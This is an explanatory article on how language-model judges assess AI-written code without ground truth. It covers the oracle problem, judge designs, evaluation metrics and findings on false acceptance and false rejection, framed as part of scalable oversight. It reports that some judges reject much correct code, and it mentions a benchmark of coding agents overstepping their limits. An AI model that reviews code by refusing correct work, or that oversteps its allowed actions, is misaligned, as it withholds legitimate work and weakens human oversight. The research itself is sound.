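# Judging whether AI-written code is correct when there is no ground truth

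## What correct code means, and why there is often nothing to check it against

Language models now write a large share of new software, and people increasingly use other language models to check whether that software is correct. A model judge is a language model that accepts, rejects or scores code. Much of the code it judges comes from coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps to finish a task. Programmers traditionally check code by running it on inputs for which they know the right outputs. Model judges appeal most when nobody knows the right outputs, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether they judge well.

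### Correct with respect to what

Code is correct or incorrect only in relation to a specification, the statement of what the code should do. A specification can be a page of mathematical logic or one line typed into a chat window, and it is often incomplete. Take the task "return the median of a list" and this candidate in Python:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
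```

The function sorts the list and returns the element at index n/2, rounded down, where n is the length of the list and indices start at zero. This gives the correct median for every list of odd length, such as 2 for [3, 1, 2]. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, but the median of an even-length list is usually defined as the average of the two middle values, which is 2.5 here. So [1, 2, 3, 4] is a counterexample, a legal input on which the code gives a wrong result.

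Whether the candidate is correct depends on its specification. Debian's *statistics.rst*, the manual for Python 3.13's statistics module as packaged for that Linux distribution, describes a function "median" that averages the two middle values and another, "median_high", that returns the larger of the two. On any non-empty list of numbers, the candidate does exactly what "median_high" should do. The same body is therefore correct if the function is meant to be "median_high" but wrong if it is meant to be "median", and a reviewer can't tell which from the body alone.

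The specification also defines which inputs are valid. Some datasets mark missing values with NaN ("not a number"), which disrupts sorting. In an example from the manual, Python returns 16.35 as the median of six entries, two of them NaN, although the median of the four real numbers is 18.75. This is the caller's mistake rather than a bug only because the manual makes callers responsible for removing NaN values first.

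Functional correctness means that the code does what the specification requires on every legal input. It is one quality among several. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of model judges in software engineering, and its definition of such a judge includes correctness as one possible criterion alongside others such as helpfulness and readability. Style concerns how the code reads, maintainability how easily someone can change it later, and security what an attacker can make it do, often through inputs that the specification's author did not anticipate. The median candidate is wrong even though it is short, clearly named and harmless.

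Correctness also doesn't depend on how closely code resembles a known good solution. *CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a task to sort the letters of each word in a sentence alphabetically. It scores several answers with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts overlapping runs of words. A wrong answer that omits one joining step scores 0.779 against the reference solution, while a correct answer that uses a different approach scores only 0.231.

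Even people who agree on all this draw the line in different places. In their catalogue of faults, Tong and Zhang rate a missing import statement as negligible because the code still achieves what the task describes, though it would normally crash if run as written. They rate a failure on edge cases as small and a logic error as major. It is not obvious which of these the median bug is, since it affects lists of even length, and half of all list lengths are even.

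### The oracle problem

A test oracle is anything that can determine whether a program's output for a given input is right. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work in 1978. By 2015, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but according to the survey, none of those advances addresses how to check the outputs. For example, a machine can produce a million lists in a second to test a function that computes medians, but checking the results still requires a person or program that knows the correct medians.

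Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case in 1982, which she called non-testable programs. People write these programs to find an answer that nobody has yet. For example, a program that counts the primes below some enormous limit has one right output, but there may be no way to learn it except by trusting another program of the same kind.

Barr and colleagues make the idea exact. Their test oracle D is a partial function: it takes a record of what a tester did to the program and what the tester then observed, and it returns true or false, or has no answer at all. They set beside it a ground truth oracle G, which always has an answer and is always right. Two definitions follow:

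- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that whatever D accepts really is acceptable.
- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that D accepts everything acceptable.

In general, no test oracle D is both sound and complete, and according to the survey, the ground truth G is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. A probabilistic version of D returns a number between 0 and 1, so it is closer to a model judge that gives scores. But both versions of D judge single runs, while a model judge usually judges a whole program, which is correct only if G would accept its behaviour on every legal input.

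The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317 publications, deals with specified oracles, which check output against a formal statement of the intended behaviour. For a median function, that statement could require the output for an even-length list to equal the average of the two middle values. This would rule out an answer of 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], but someone has to write the statement first.

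Another 245 publications derive an oracle from something else that already exists. One option is a second, independently written version of the program, which Davis and Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle. For example, Python's own median and the candidate give different results on the first even-length list whose middle values differ. Metamorphic testing needs only one program, because it checks relations that must hold between that program's runs. If the sign of every number in a list is flipped, the sign of the median must flip too. The candidate returns 3 on [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 on [−1, −2, −3, −4], so at least one output is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing that the first median should be 2.5. The choice of relation matters, though, because the candidate always passes some checks, such as whether shuffling a list leaves its median unchanged.

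Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, rely on general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault. Given the empty list, the candidate tries to read the element at position zero and stops with an error. That error may not be a fault, as Barr and colleagues warn that behaviour abnormal in one system can be normal in another.

The last 56 publications concern what to do when no automatic oracle is available and a person has to check the output. This takes a lot of work, and people make mistakes. The survey reports an experiment by Staats and others in which a tool called Daikon proposed rules that a set of Java programs seemed to obey, and people judged whether each rule was true. They classified half of the false rules as true.

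Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that, even in principle, no general procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it returns the median of every list. The theorem still allows special methods that settle particular programs, and checkers that sometimes give no answer or a wrong one. Test suites, proof tools and model judges are all checkers of this kind.

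### What a test suite stands in for

Since researchers can't obtain G, they substitute an execution label, which records whether the code passes or fails a set of tests. In most studies of model judges, "ground truth" means the execution label from a test suite that the judge never sees. This is very different from the term's meaning in Barr and colleagues, where ground truth is right by definition.

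A programming exercise from Invent with Python asks for a median function and tells readers that their solution is correct if a list of assertions all hold. Counting the repetitions of a loop, there are 1,004 assertions: one for the empty list, one for a list of three numbers, one for a list of ten, one for a list of nine, and a thousand for random shuffles of the same nine. When the assertions are checked one at a time, the candidate above satisfies 1,002 of them. It fails on the empty list and on the list of ten, where it returns 6 instead of 5.5. Without those two assertions, it would pass the whole suite, because every remaining list has an odd length. The candidate would then be labelled correct, and a judge that spotted the bug would be marked wrong.

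How often real benchmarks contain errors of this kind has to be measured. The definitions imply only that an execution label is evidence about correctness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on which inputs the test writer included.

### Three situations that "no ground truth" covers

People use the phrase "no ground truth" for situations that have little in common.

In a benchmark, the answer exists, but the researchers withhold it from the judge. HumanEval-X, one of the datasets that Tong and Zhang use, has 164 introductory tasks, each with a description, some tests and a reference solution by a human programmer. The researchers run each piece of code to label it correct or incorrect. They can then show the judge only the task and the code, and compare its verdict with the label. Such a judge is called reference-free because it sees no trusted solution, tests or expected outputs.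 This setup lets the researchers count the judge's mistakes, but a judge is least needed for code that already has good tests.

In other cases the correct answer is definite, but checking the code against it takes more work than anyone wants to do. Tong and Zhang note that many tasks come with no tests, or too few to cover the corner cases. For some tasks, such as collecting data from web pages, a tester must first build stubs and mock objects, which stand in for the other software the code uses. He and colleagues add that setting up an environment in which the code will run also takes work. Suppose the median function is deep inside a hospital's reporting system that starts only with a particular database and a six-year-old version of a library. The correct output for [1, 2, 3, 4] is still 2.5, but finding out what the system prints might take a week. Weyuker's non-testable programs are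 the extreme case, where checking takes more effort than anyone can put in. A coding agent can write its own tests with little effort, but if it takes the median to be the upper of the two middle values, it will write a test that wrongly expects 3.

Sometimes the specification doesn't determine the correct behavior, and spending more on checking won't help. "Return the median of a list" doesn't specify what to do with an empty list. Python's own median function raises a dedicated error, according to Debian's copy of the manual. The assertions in the Invent with Python exercise require the value None. A JavaScript median function in the source repositories of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, returns NaN. These behaviors are all sensible but incompatible. The task also doesn't specify whether the function may reorder the caller's list. The sorting method suggested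 in the exercise does so, while the JavaScript function sorts a copy.

Running a candidate function on an empty list can show that it stops with an error, but not whether the person who asked for the function would mind. That person may never have thought about it. Barr and colleagues describe written documentation as often partial and ambiguous, and they allow for the philosophical position that correctness is whatever the human judges it to be. If that position is right, a judge that must answer "accept" or "reject" when the specification doesn't cover the case is guessing what somebody wants. Grading that guess against a test suite measures whether it matches the guess of the suite's author.

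This distinction affects how to interpret evidence. An accuracy figure from a benchmark applies to the hospital system only if the system's code and bugs are similar enough to those in the benchmark, and it provides very little evidence about the empty list.

### Two kinds of error, and why they began to matter more

A judge can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is accepting incorrect code, such as the median candidate if the usual definition of a median applies. False rejection is rejecting correct code, for instance when odd variable names lead the judge to reject a version that properly averages the middle values. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors misses and false alarms, the older terms from decision theory, and defines an oracle more modestly as a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed.

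In the survey's vocabulary, a judge is sound if it makes no false acceptances and complete if it makes no false rejections. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a judge that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A false rejection wastes someone's time, while a false acceptance puts a bug into use. A verdict can also be right by luck. For example, a judge that rejects the median candidate only because of the empty list, and overlooks even-length lists, will still reach the same verdict as any test suite that includes [1, 2, 3, 4].

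For most of the history of software, people dealt with the oracle problem by reading code. The person who wrote a function usually knew what it was for, and a colleague could look it over. Once agents wrote much of the code, producing it took little effort, but reading it still took a lot. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, specialised knowledge and money it takes. He and colleagues also found that the number of studies on model judges in the field rose from 15 in 2024 to 26 in the first eight months of 2025.

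AI safety researchers study this difficulty as part of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to keep human supervision effective as AI output outgrows what people can check unaided. Using one model to judge another's code is among the most direct of these methods. A person can check the judging model's assessment of three lines that compute a median, and researchers hope its assessment is also useful for a four-thousand-line change that no one will read.

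## How a model judges code by reading it

A judge that never runs the code must rely on text alone. Tong and Zhang define such a judge as a function f(c, t) of a piece of code c and a task description t. The function returns either 0 (reject) or 1 (accept), or a number for how far the code departs from what the user wanted. He et al. add further inputs, including the criteria and an optional reference solution, and their judge can return an explanation and suggested repairs along with its verdict.

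The same judge can give different verdicts on the same code, although the notation doesn't show this. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt. *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats judge design as a search for the prompt whose verdicts most often match the true labels, while the model stays fixed. Most of the methods below differ only in what they put in the prompt and in what order.

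A model asked for code usually returns it with comments and an explanation, so a judge can be shown the full response or only the code. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for model judges, verdicts were better on average when the judge saw the full response than when it saw the code alone, and removing the comments made them significantly worse. Relying on the comments is risky, though, because the model that wrote them also wrote any bugs in the code.

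### One candidate or two

A single-candidate, or pointwise, judge reads one answer and accepts, rejects or grades it. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one.

Grading answers separately is often too coarse to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. *CodeJudgeBench* runs unit tests on five answers to each question and pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. When judges graded each answer on its own from 1 to 5, several models gave both answers in a pair the same grade about half the time.

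Pairwise judging forces a choice, but it takes more judgments than grading each answer separately. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) says that ranking N answers takes on the order of N² comparisons. Ranking 20 answers would take 190 comparisons, while grading them separately would take 20 grades. Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and the usual remedy, running both orders, doubles the number of comparisons. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) measured this bias by swapping the two answers. On code translation and code generation, the most accurate methods gave the same result in both orders less than 25% of the time. Those methods ran on models of the GPT-4o generation, so the figure shows a risk of the pairwise format more than it measures how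 consistent current judges are.

A pairwise comparison also doesn't establish whether the winner works. The median function from the previous section should beat a version that doesn't sort its input, but it still returns 3 instead of 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. Pairwise judging is useful for choosing among an agent's attempts, but deciding whether to use the chosen attempt requires judging it on its own.

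### Grades and probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it computes a probability for every possible token. An ordinary judge prints a single grade and discards the rest of this information. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, keep the distribution and take its average:

score = Σ p(v) × φ(v)

Here v ranges over the possible grades, p(v) is the probability of grade v, and φ(v) is its numerical value. Suppose a judge grades two median functions from 1 to 5, a faulty one and a correct one that averages the two middle values. It assigns the faulty function probability 0.5 of a 5, 0.3 of a 4 and 0.2 of a 3, and the correct function 0.8 of a 5 and 0.2 of a 4. An ordinary judge that prints the most probable grade would give both a 5. The probability-weighted averages are 4.3 and 4.8, so the correct function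 scores higher.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the records of two agent runs, analysed them and then graded each on a 20-step scale. Ties occurred in 26.7% of comparisons with ordinary grades and in none with averaged scores.

One of their cases shows that a judge can notice a flaw without reflecting it in the grade. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The other compared its results against an altered copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. The judge's written analysis reliably identified the flaw but described it mildly. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge gave the two runs equal grades in 88 of 100 repetitions and graded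 the correct run higher in the other 12. Averaging over the same five grades put the correct run ahead 69 times and behind 31 times, and using a 20-step scale improved this to 77 and 23. Both results are better than breaking the 88 ties by coin toss, which would have given about 56 correct choices. But the judge's original grades never put the wrong run ahead, whereas averaging on the 20-step scale did so 23 times. Whether averaging is an improvement therefore depends on whether a person can review the ties.

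The full method averages the score over repeated runs and over several criteria, and Kwok and colleagues measured what each step adds to the share of pairs ranked correctly:

- Using the probabilities of 20 grade tokens instead of one raised it from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Sixteen repeated evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%.
- Splitting correctness into three criteria raised it to 78.3%, from between 75.2% and 76.4% for any one of them. The criteria are whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

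These gains are modest. Repeating the judgment reduces random variation but not bias, so a judge that always overlooks even-length lists will overlook them all sixteen times. Splitting the judgment into criteria can also make a fault count for less. The median function returns a number, as it should, and runs without errors on every non-empty list, so its bug lowers only the first of three equally weighted scores.

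The score is also not a probability that the code is correct. To compare two runs, Kwok and colleagues rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and compute the preference for run i over run j as 1/(1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)), where R is the rescaled score. Even if one run gets the highest possible score and the other the lowest, the result is only about 0.73. This works as a weight in a tournament between candidates, which is how they use it. With five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, the tournament's choice succeeded on 86.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 83.1% for an average attempt and 92.1% for always picking the best attempt. The judge thus achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, it achieved about a quarter, raising the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2% out of a possible 84.4%.

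Token probabilities aren't available for some companies' models, including GPT-5.5. Kwok and colleagues get around this by having GPT-5.5 write the analysis and passing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they can read. In a single evaluation, this method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) criticizes these scores because many of them lie very close together and because a score doesn't record what the judge checked. A person who sees a score of 4.3 for the median function can't tell whether the judge considered an even-length list. How the judge reads the code matters more for this than how it reports the result.

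### Four ways to organise the reading

The simplest method is to ask the model for a verdict. Tong and Zhang's plainest prompt gives the task and the code and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer, while the version that Patel and colleagues use also requires reasoning. In a single response, the model has to work out what the code does, what the task requires and whether the two agree. If it traces the median function on [1, 2, 3, 4], it should get 3, compare that with the correct median of 2.5 and reject the code. If it tries [3, 1, 2], or stops at "sorts the list and takes the middle element", it will probably accept the code.

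Asking a model for reasoning doesn't guarantee that its verdict follows from that reasoning. In one of Tong and Zhang's examples, the task is to find the largest number in a list that occurs at least as often as its own value. The judge first says that the correct code lacks required functions, then supports this by claiming that the code ignores frequency, although it counts frequencies and compares them. In another example, the code is an empty stub, but the model writes its own complete solution and then concludes that the code meets the requirements.

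In 2024, Tong and Zhang addressed this by splitting the judgment into two calls. In the first, the model analyses the code against the task and is told not to write a corrected version. In the second, it sees only the analysis and turns it into a yes or no. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and no reference solution, this raised accuracy on HumanEval-X from 65.2% to 73.1%. The second call can't repair a bad analysis, though. When they inspected 600 failures, 53% came from misreading the code's logic, 26% from misreading the task and 21% from demanding error handling that the task didn't need. A judge making the last kind of error might correctly reject the median function but for the wrong reason, that it doesn't check for text in the list.

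Their second method replaces the verdict with a list of faults. The model receives a catalogue of fault types, finds any that apply and labels each with a severity. A fixed formula then subtracts 5 points from 100 for each small fault, 50 for each major one and 100 for each fatal one, raises any negative total to zero, and divides by 100. They chose these penalties by trying several settings on 32 tasks.

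For the median function, the score depends on how the model labels the bug. If the model files even-length lists under edge cases, the score is 0.95. If it calls the same bug a logic error, the score is 0.50, or 0.45 if it also lists the empty list as an edge case. If it overlooks both, the score is 1. So the model can find the bug and describe it accurately, and the code can still get a nearly perfect score. This makes more sense given that Tong and Zhang compared the score with developers' ratings of how useful a snippet was, from 0 to 4, and a median function that needs one more line is quite useful. For judging correctness, the list of faults is more useful than the total.

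Patel and colleagues try to prevent misreadings of the code by separating comprehension from judgment. Their method works as follows:

1. An explainer model receives the task and the code and writes a neutral description of what the code does, including worked examples. Its prompt forbids criticism and tells it to describe the behaviour even where that contradicts the task.
2. An evaluator model receives the task and the description, but not the code. Its prompt tells it to assume that the description is faithful and to decide whether the described behaviour meets the requirements.

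The main example is a function that returns the sum and product of a list and should return 0 and 1 for an empty list. The code starts the sum at 0 and the product at 1, so it handles the empty list without a special check. Tong and Zhang's method rejected the code for lacking that check. The explainer traced the code on an empty list and reported that the loop never runs and the result is (0, 1), and the evaluator accepted the code.

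The same explanation also walked through [1, 2, 3, 4]. If the explainer picked that list for the median function, its description would include the returned value, 3, and the evaluator would have a good chance of catching the bug. But if the description is only "sorts the list and returns the middle value", it leaves out the bug, and the evaluator can't catch it. Patel and colleagues report that most of the false acceptances came from descriptions too coarse to mention small bugs, such as "<=" in place of "<". More detailed descriptions made the evaluator too cautious again. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of explainer. On three of the datasets, it stayed below 60% with either of the two weaker explainers, whichever model did the evaluating, and was above 62% with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer.

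Their headline result, an F1 score up to 68% higher than the best alternative, needs careful reading because a judge can get a fairly high F1 by accepting everything. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted code that is correct and the share of correct code that the judge accepts. Half of the code in these tests is correct, so accepting everything gives an F1 of about 66.7 and an accuracy of 50%. On Python tasks from HumanEval-X, GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 72.6 and an accuracy of 71.5% with the two-step method. When a single prompt asked for comprehension and then judgment, its F1 was 40.3 and its accuracy was 60.8%. This is good evidence that separating the two steps helps. On competition problems, the method's best F1 was 66.7 with an accuracy of 51.2%, which is almost the same as accepting everything.

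The same experiments show that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of wrong code. Tong and Zhang's two-call method had scored 80.8% on Python with GPT-3.5, judging code from models that were trying to solve the task. It scored 55.3% with GPT-4o-mini in the tests by Patel and colleagues, which mixed correct solutions with copies in which a model had inserted a subtle bug, and added misleading comments to half of the code. *Semantic vs Structural Signals* reports a similar split. Explicit judges, especially larger ones, did well on generated code but failed to separate correct solutions from minimally altered ones. The probability that a model assigns to the code's text given the task separated those pairs consistently but did worse on generated code. The median function falls between the two kinds of wrong code, because its bug is a natural mistake but differs from a correct solution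 by only one missing case.

A fourth approach, from *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2025), also spells out the task. It judges scripts that repair faults in computer systems, written in the command language Bash. The judge first lists the functions the task requires, then writes a description of what the script does. Finally, it compares the two to check whether the script does everything required and nothing else.

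For the median task, a careful extraction would list "for an even number of values, return the average of the middle two". The description of the code doesn't include this, so the first direction fails and the judge rejects the code. If the extraction lists only "sort the values and return the middle one", the two lists match and the judge accepts the buggy code. The second direction doesn't help because the function does nothing extra, though it could catch a version that also reorders the caller's list.

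The printed example from Vo and colleagues shows how loose the matching can be. The task is to find which group owns the most files under /home. The first extracted requirement is to check that /home exists. This isn't part of the task, so a correct one-line script without the check might fail the comparison. The script being judged also prints the number of files, which wasn't requested, and the judge accepts it.

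To test the method, Vo and colleagues had a model write scripts for 150 tasks, ran them against tests and compared the judge's verdicts with the test results. Agreement was up to 8% higher than for ICE-Score, an earlier judge that grades code from 0 to 4. Each of the three test suites has only 50 tasks, so the largest gain is about four scripts. A variant that turned the script into pseudocode instead of a description did slightly worse. Feeding the judge's comments back to the model that wrote the code sometimes had a larger effect. Llama-3.3-70B went from 52% to 76% on system tasks with this feedback, compared with 64% when it reviewed its own work. On the other two suites, self-review worked slightly better for the same model.

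### What counts as reference-free

A reference-free judge sees no trusted solution, tests or expected outputs. It may see any amount of other material, including solutions, tests and outputs, as long as nobody has vouched that the material is correct.

A judge that sees a human programmer's fix is therefore not reference-free, however it uses the fix. *Human-Like Code Quality Evaluation through LLM-based Recursive Semantic Comprehension* (2024) has a model describe code and compare the descriptions, like the methods above, but one of the descriptions is of a known correct solution. A judge that reads trusted tests without running them is not reference-free either. *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (2025) built judges with and without access to the tests and found that those shown the tests did significantly better. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical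 Python tasks, Tong and Zhang's two-call method was right 54.6% of the time without a reference solution and 74.6% with one. Combining results obtained with and without references would therefore make judging code by reading it look much more reliable than it is.

Examples inside the task are harder to classify. Many programming exercises include an input with its correct output, and Tong and Zhang instruct the model to refer to the example. By convention, such examples are part of the specification, so the judge still counts as reference-free. But adding the line "[1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2.5" to the median task would remove most of the difficulty, so results from well-specified exercises may not apply to one-line requests.

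A judge that writes its own tests counts as reference-free, because the expected outputs come from its own reading of the task. MCTS-Judge, one of the methods Patel and colleagues tested, works through test cases by reasoning alone, so the model guesses both the expected and the actual output. Running the tests would make the actual output certain but not the expected one, so a judge that wrongly expects 3 from the median function would still accept it. A judge that runs its tests remains reference-free, but it no longer judges by reading alone. A judge that makes its own reference also counts, because that reference comes from a model. For example, *REVISEVAL*, a method for evaluating ordinary text, has a model revise the answer and then compares the answer with the revision, which no one has checked and so isn't ground truth.

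A judge that sees several candidates at once is also reference-free, provided that nobody has marked one as correct. Comparing candidates can still help it find errors. If one median function averages the middle values and another doesn't, the judge can focus on the inputs where their results differ. Benchmarks that always pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, as *CodeJudgeBench* does, also help the judge less obviously, because it can't make the mistake of approving two bad answers. In ordinary use all the candidates may be wrong, so accuracy on such pairs doesn't predict how often a judge will wrongly accept a single piece of code.

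Kwok and colleagues show their judge records that include the output of commands the agent ran. The judge is still reference-free if those commands ran checks that the agent wrote itself, because the output is then only the agent's claims with some evidence attached. But if the records show results from a test suite that the project's maintainers trust, the judge has seen part of the answer.

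## How far judges agree with the results of running the code

Most studies compare a judge's verdicts with the results of running the code and report agreement as a single percentage. That percentage also depends on how much of the code was correct, how subtle the bugs were and how good the tests were, so the same judge can look excellent in one study and close to useless in another.

### What each measure hides

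Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the execution labels. It is easy to understand, but a judge can score well without examining the code. If 80% of the code is correct, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate.

Reporting two error rates avoids this problem. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect code that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct code that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of 0%, but its false acceptance rate of 100% shows that it catches no incorrect code.

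Neither rate gives users what they most want to know, which is how likely a piece of code is to be correct once the judge has accepted it. That also depends on the base rate, the share of the judged code that is in fact correct:

share of acceptances that are right = b × a / (b × a + (1 − b) × f)

In this formula, b is the base rate, a is the share of correct code that the judge accepts, and f is the false acceptance rate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct code and 20% of incorrect code. If 800 of 1,000 programs are correct, it accepts 720 correct programs and 40 incorrect ones, so about 95% of its acceptances are right. If only 200 are correct, it accepts 180 correct programs and 160 incorrect ones, so only about 53% of its acceptances are right. Its accuracy falls much less, from 88% to 82%.

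A team runs into this when it moves a judge from routine tasks, which its coding agent usually gets right, to hard ones, which the agent usually gets wrong. If the team has no tests, it also doesn't know the base rate of correct code.

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same numbers of acceptances and rejections at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. The judge in the example has a kappa of 0.65 when 80% of the code is correct and 0.55 when 20% is correct.

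Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all cases fall on one side. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attempts to make models fail, two judges agreed on 87% of cases but had a kappa of −0.053. One judge passed about 3% of the cases and the other 10%, so chance alone would have produced slightly more agreement than they showed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, reports near-zero and negative kappas between judges and human annotators, largely because some violations hardly ever occurred. Such a kappa can mean that the judge misses the rare cases, or that there are too few of them to tell. If only 2% of the code were correct, the example judge would have a kappa of 0.12 with the same error rates. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge accepts too much or too little.

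A judge that gives scores needs a cut-off to accept or reject programs, but AUC (area under the curve) measures its performance without one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the base rate has no effect. A judge that gives every correct program 0.99 and every incorrect one 0.98 has a perfect AUC of 1, but accepting all code that scores above 0.5 would still let every incorrect program through. AUC doesn't show where to set the cut-off, and finding a good one requires labelled code.

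### Short functions, judged one at a time

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions, some written by human programmers and the rest by the same eight models. The tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects. Each judge saw a description, a signature and one candidate function, but no reference solution. The researchers tried four prompts, including Tong and Zhang's two-call method, and collected 80,556 usable verdicts.

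GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but its kappa was only 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python. On Java it accepted 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the incorrect ones. On Python it accepted fewer of both, 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the incorrect ones. If half the code were correct, fewer than 60% of the functions it accepted in either language would be correct. The choice of prompt made little difference, and neither did leaving out functions that depend on other code.

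Crupi and colleagues then read a sample of the judge's mistakes. Among the false acceptances, 37% were bugs that the judge missed, 32% came from not knowing about other parts of the project, and 27% came from ambiguous task descriptions. The most common cause of false rejection, at 33%, was that the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or complained that something was missing when it was there. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 47% of the human-written Java solutions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of all the passing Java code.

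In a further experiment, the researchers used a tool to insert a small fault into each of 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted. Both models rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions, whereas GPT-4-turbo caught only half of the mistakes that models had made in Java on their own. A random edit to working code is probably easier to spot than a misunderstanding that runs through a whole function. But GPT-4-turbo's verdicts were also unstable, since it rejected 21% of Java functions and 36% of Python functions after a rewrite that left their behaviour unchanged.

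Newer models tend to make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 small Python tasks, one solution at a time. On MBPP, a set of short exercises, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted only 6.6% of the buggy solutions but rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. On HumanEval, whose tasks are better specified, the figures were 2.4% and 26.2%. The MBPP rates give an accuracy of about 67% when half the solutions are correct, as in this test, but would give 83% if a fifth were correct and 52% if four fifths were.

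Most of the wrong code in this study is working solutions with an inserted fault, the kind that GPT-4-turbo also caught easily. The low false acceptance rates may therefore be due as much to how easy the bugs were to catch as to how good the judges are.

Jin and Chen also found that asking for more output can make a judge harsher. When GPT-4o answered only yes or no, it rejected 35.9% of the correct MBPP solutions. This rose to 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 87.9% when it had to propose a fix as well. Requiring an explanation also cut false acceptances from 3.7% to zero, but that meant only 19 fewer buggy solutions accepted, compared with about 196 more correct ones rejected. But Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little when it had to explain, and Mistral Small became more lenient on HumanEval. In almost half of the 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the judge claimed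 that the algorithm was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, it enforced a requirement that wasn't in the task.

### Choosing between a right and a wrong answer

*CodeJudgeBench* asks judges to pick the better of two answers, and each pair contains one correct answer. This is easier than accepting or rejecting a single program, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs based on programming contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and it covers three tasks. In code generation, the judge compares two solutions. In code repair, it compares two attempts to fix a faulty program, given the program and its error message. In test writing, it compares two test cases, each an input with a claimed output.

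The 26 judges fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did far better than the others:

| Judge | Reasoning model | Generation | Repair | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
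| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

Self-Taught-70B was trained to judge, but Qwen3-8B beat it on all three tasks with about a ninth as many parameters. Special training didn't help reasoning models much either. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained for judging, scored below the general-purpose Qwen3-32B on every task. Test writing was the hardest task overall, perhaps because the judge has no code to examine and must work out the right output from the problem statement. Judges that write their own tests also have to work out the right output this way.

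The benchmark also divides its pairs into easy, medium and hard. A pair counts as hard if few of the strongest judges got it right. Low scores on hard pairs therefore partly reflect how the pairs were labelled, which helps explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could score 43% on hard generation pairs, worse than a coin toss. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, found the same pattern with two small Qwen3 judges, which scored 94.3% on easy pairs, 75.0% on medium and 45.1% on hard. When they ran the same models in a three-agent pipeline that breaks each judgment into separate claims and checks them, overall accuracy fell from 73.4% to 20.7%, mostly because the pipeline rated the two solutions as equally good.

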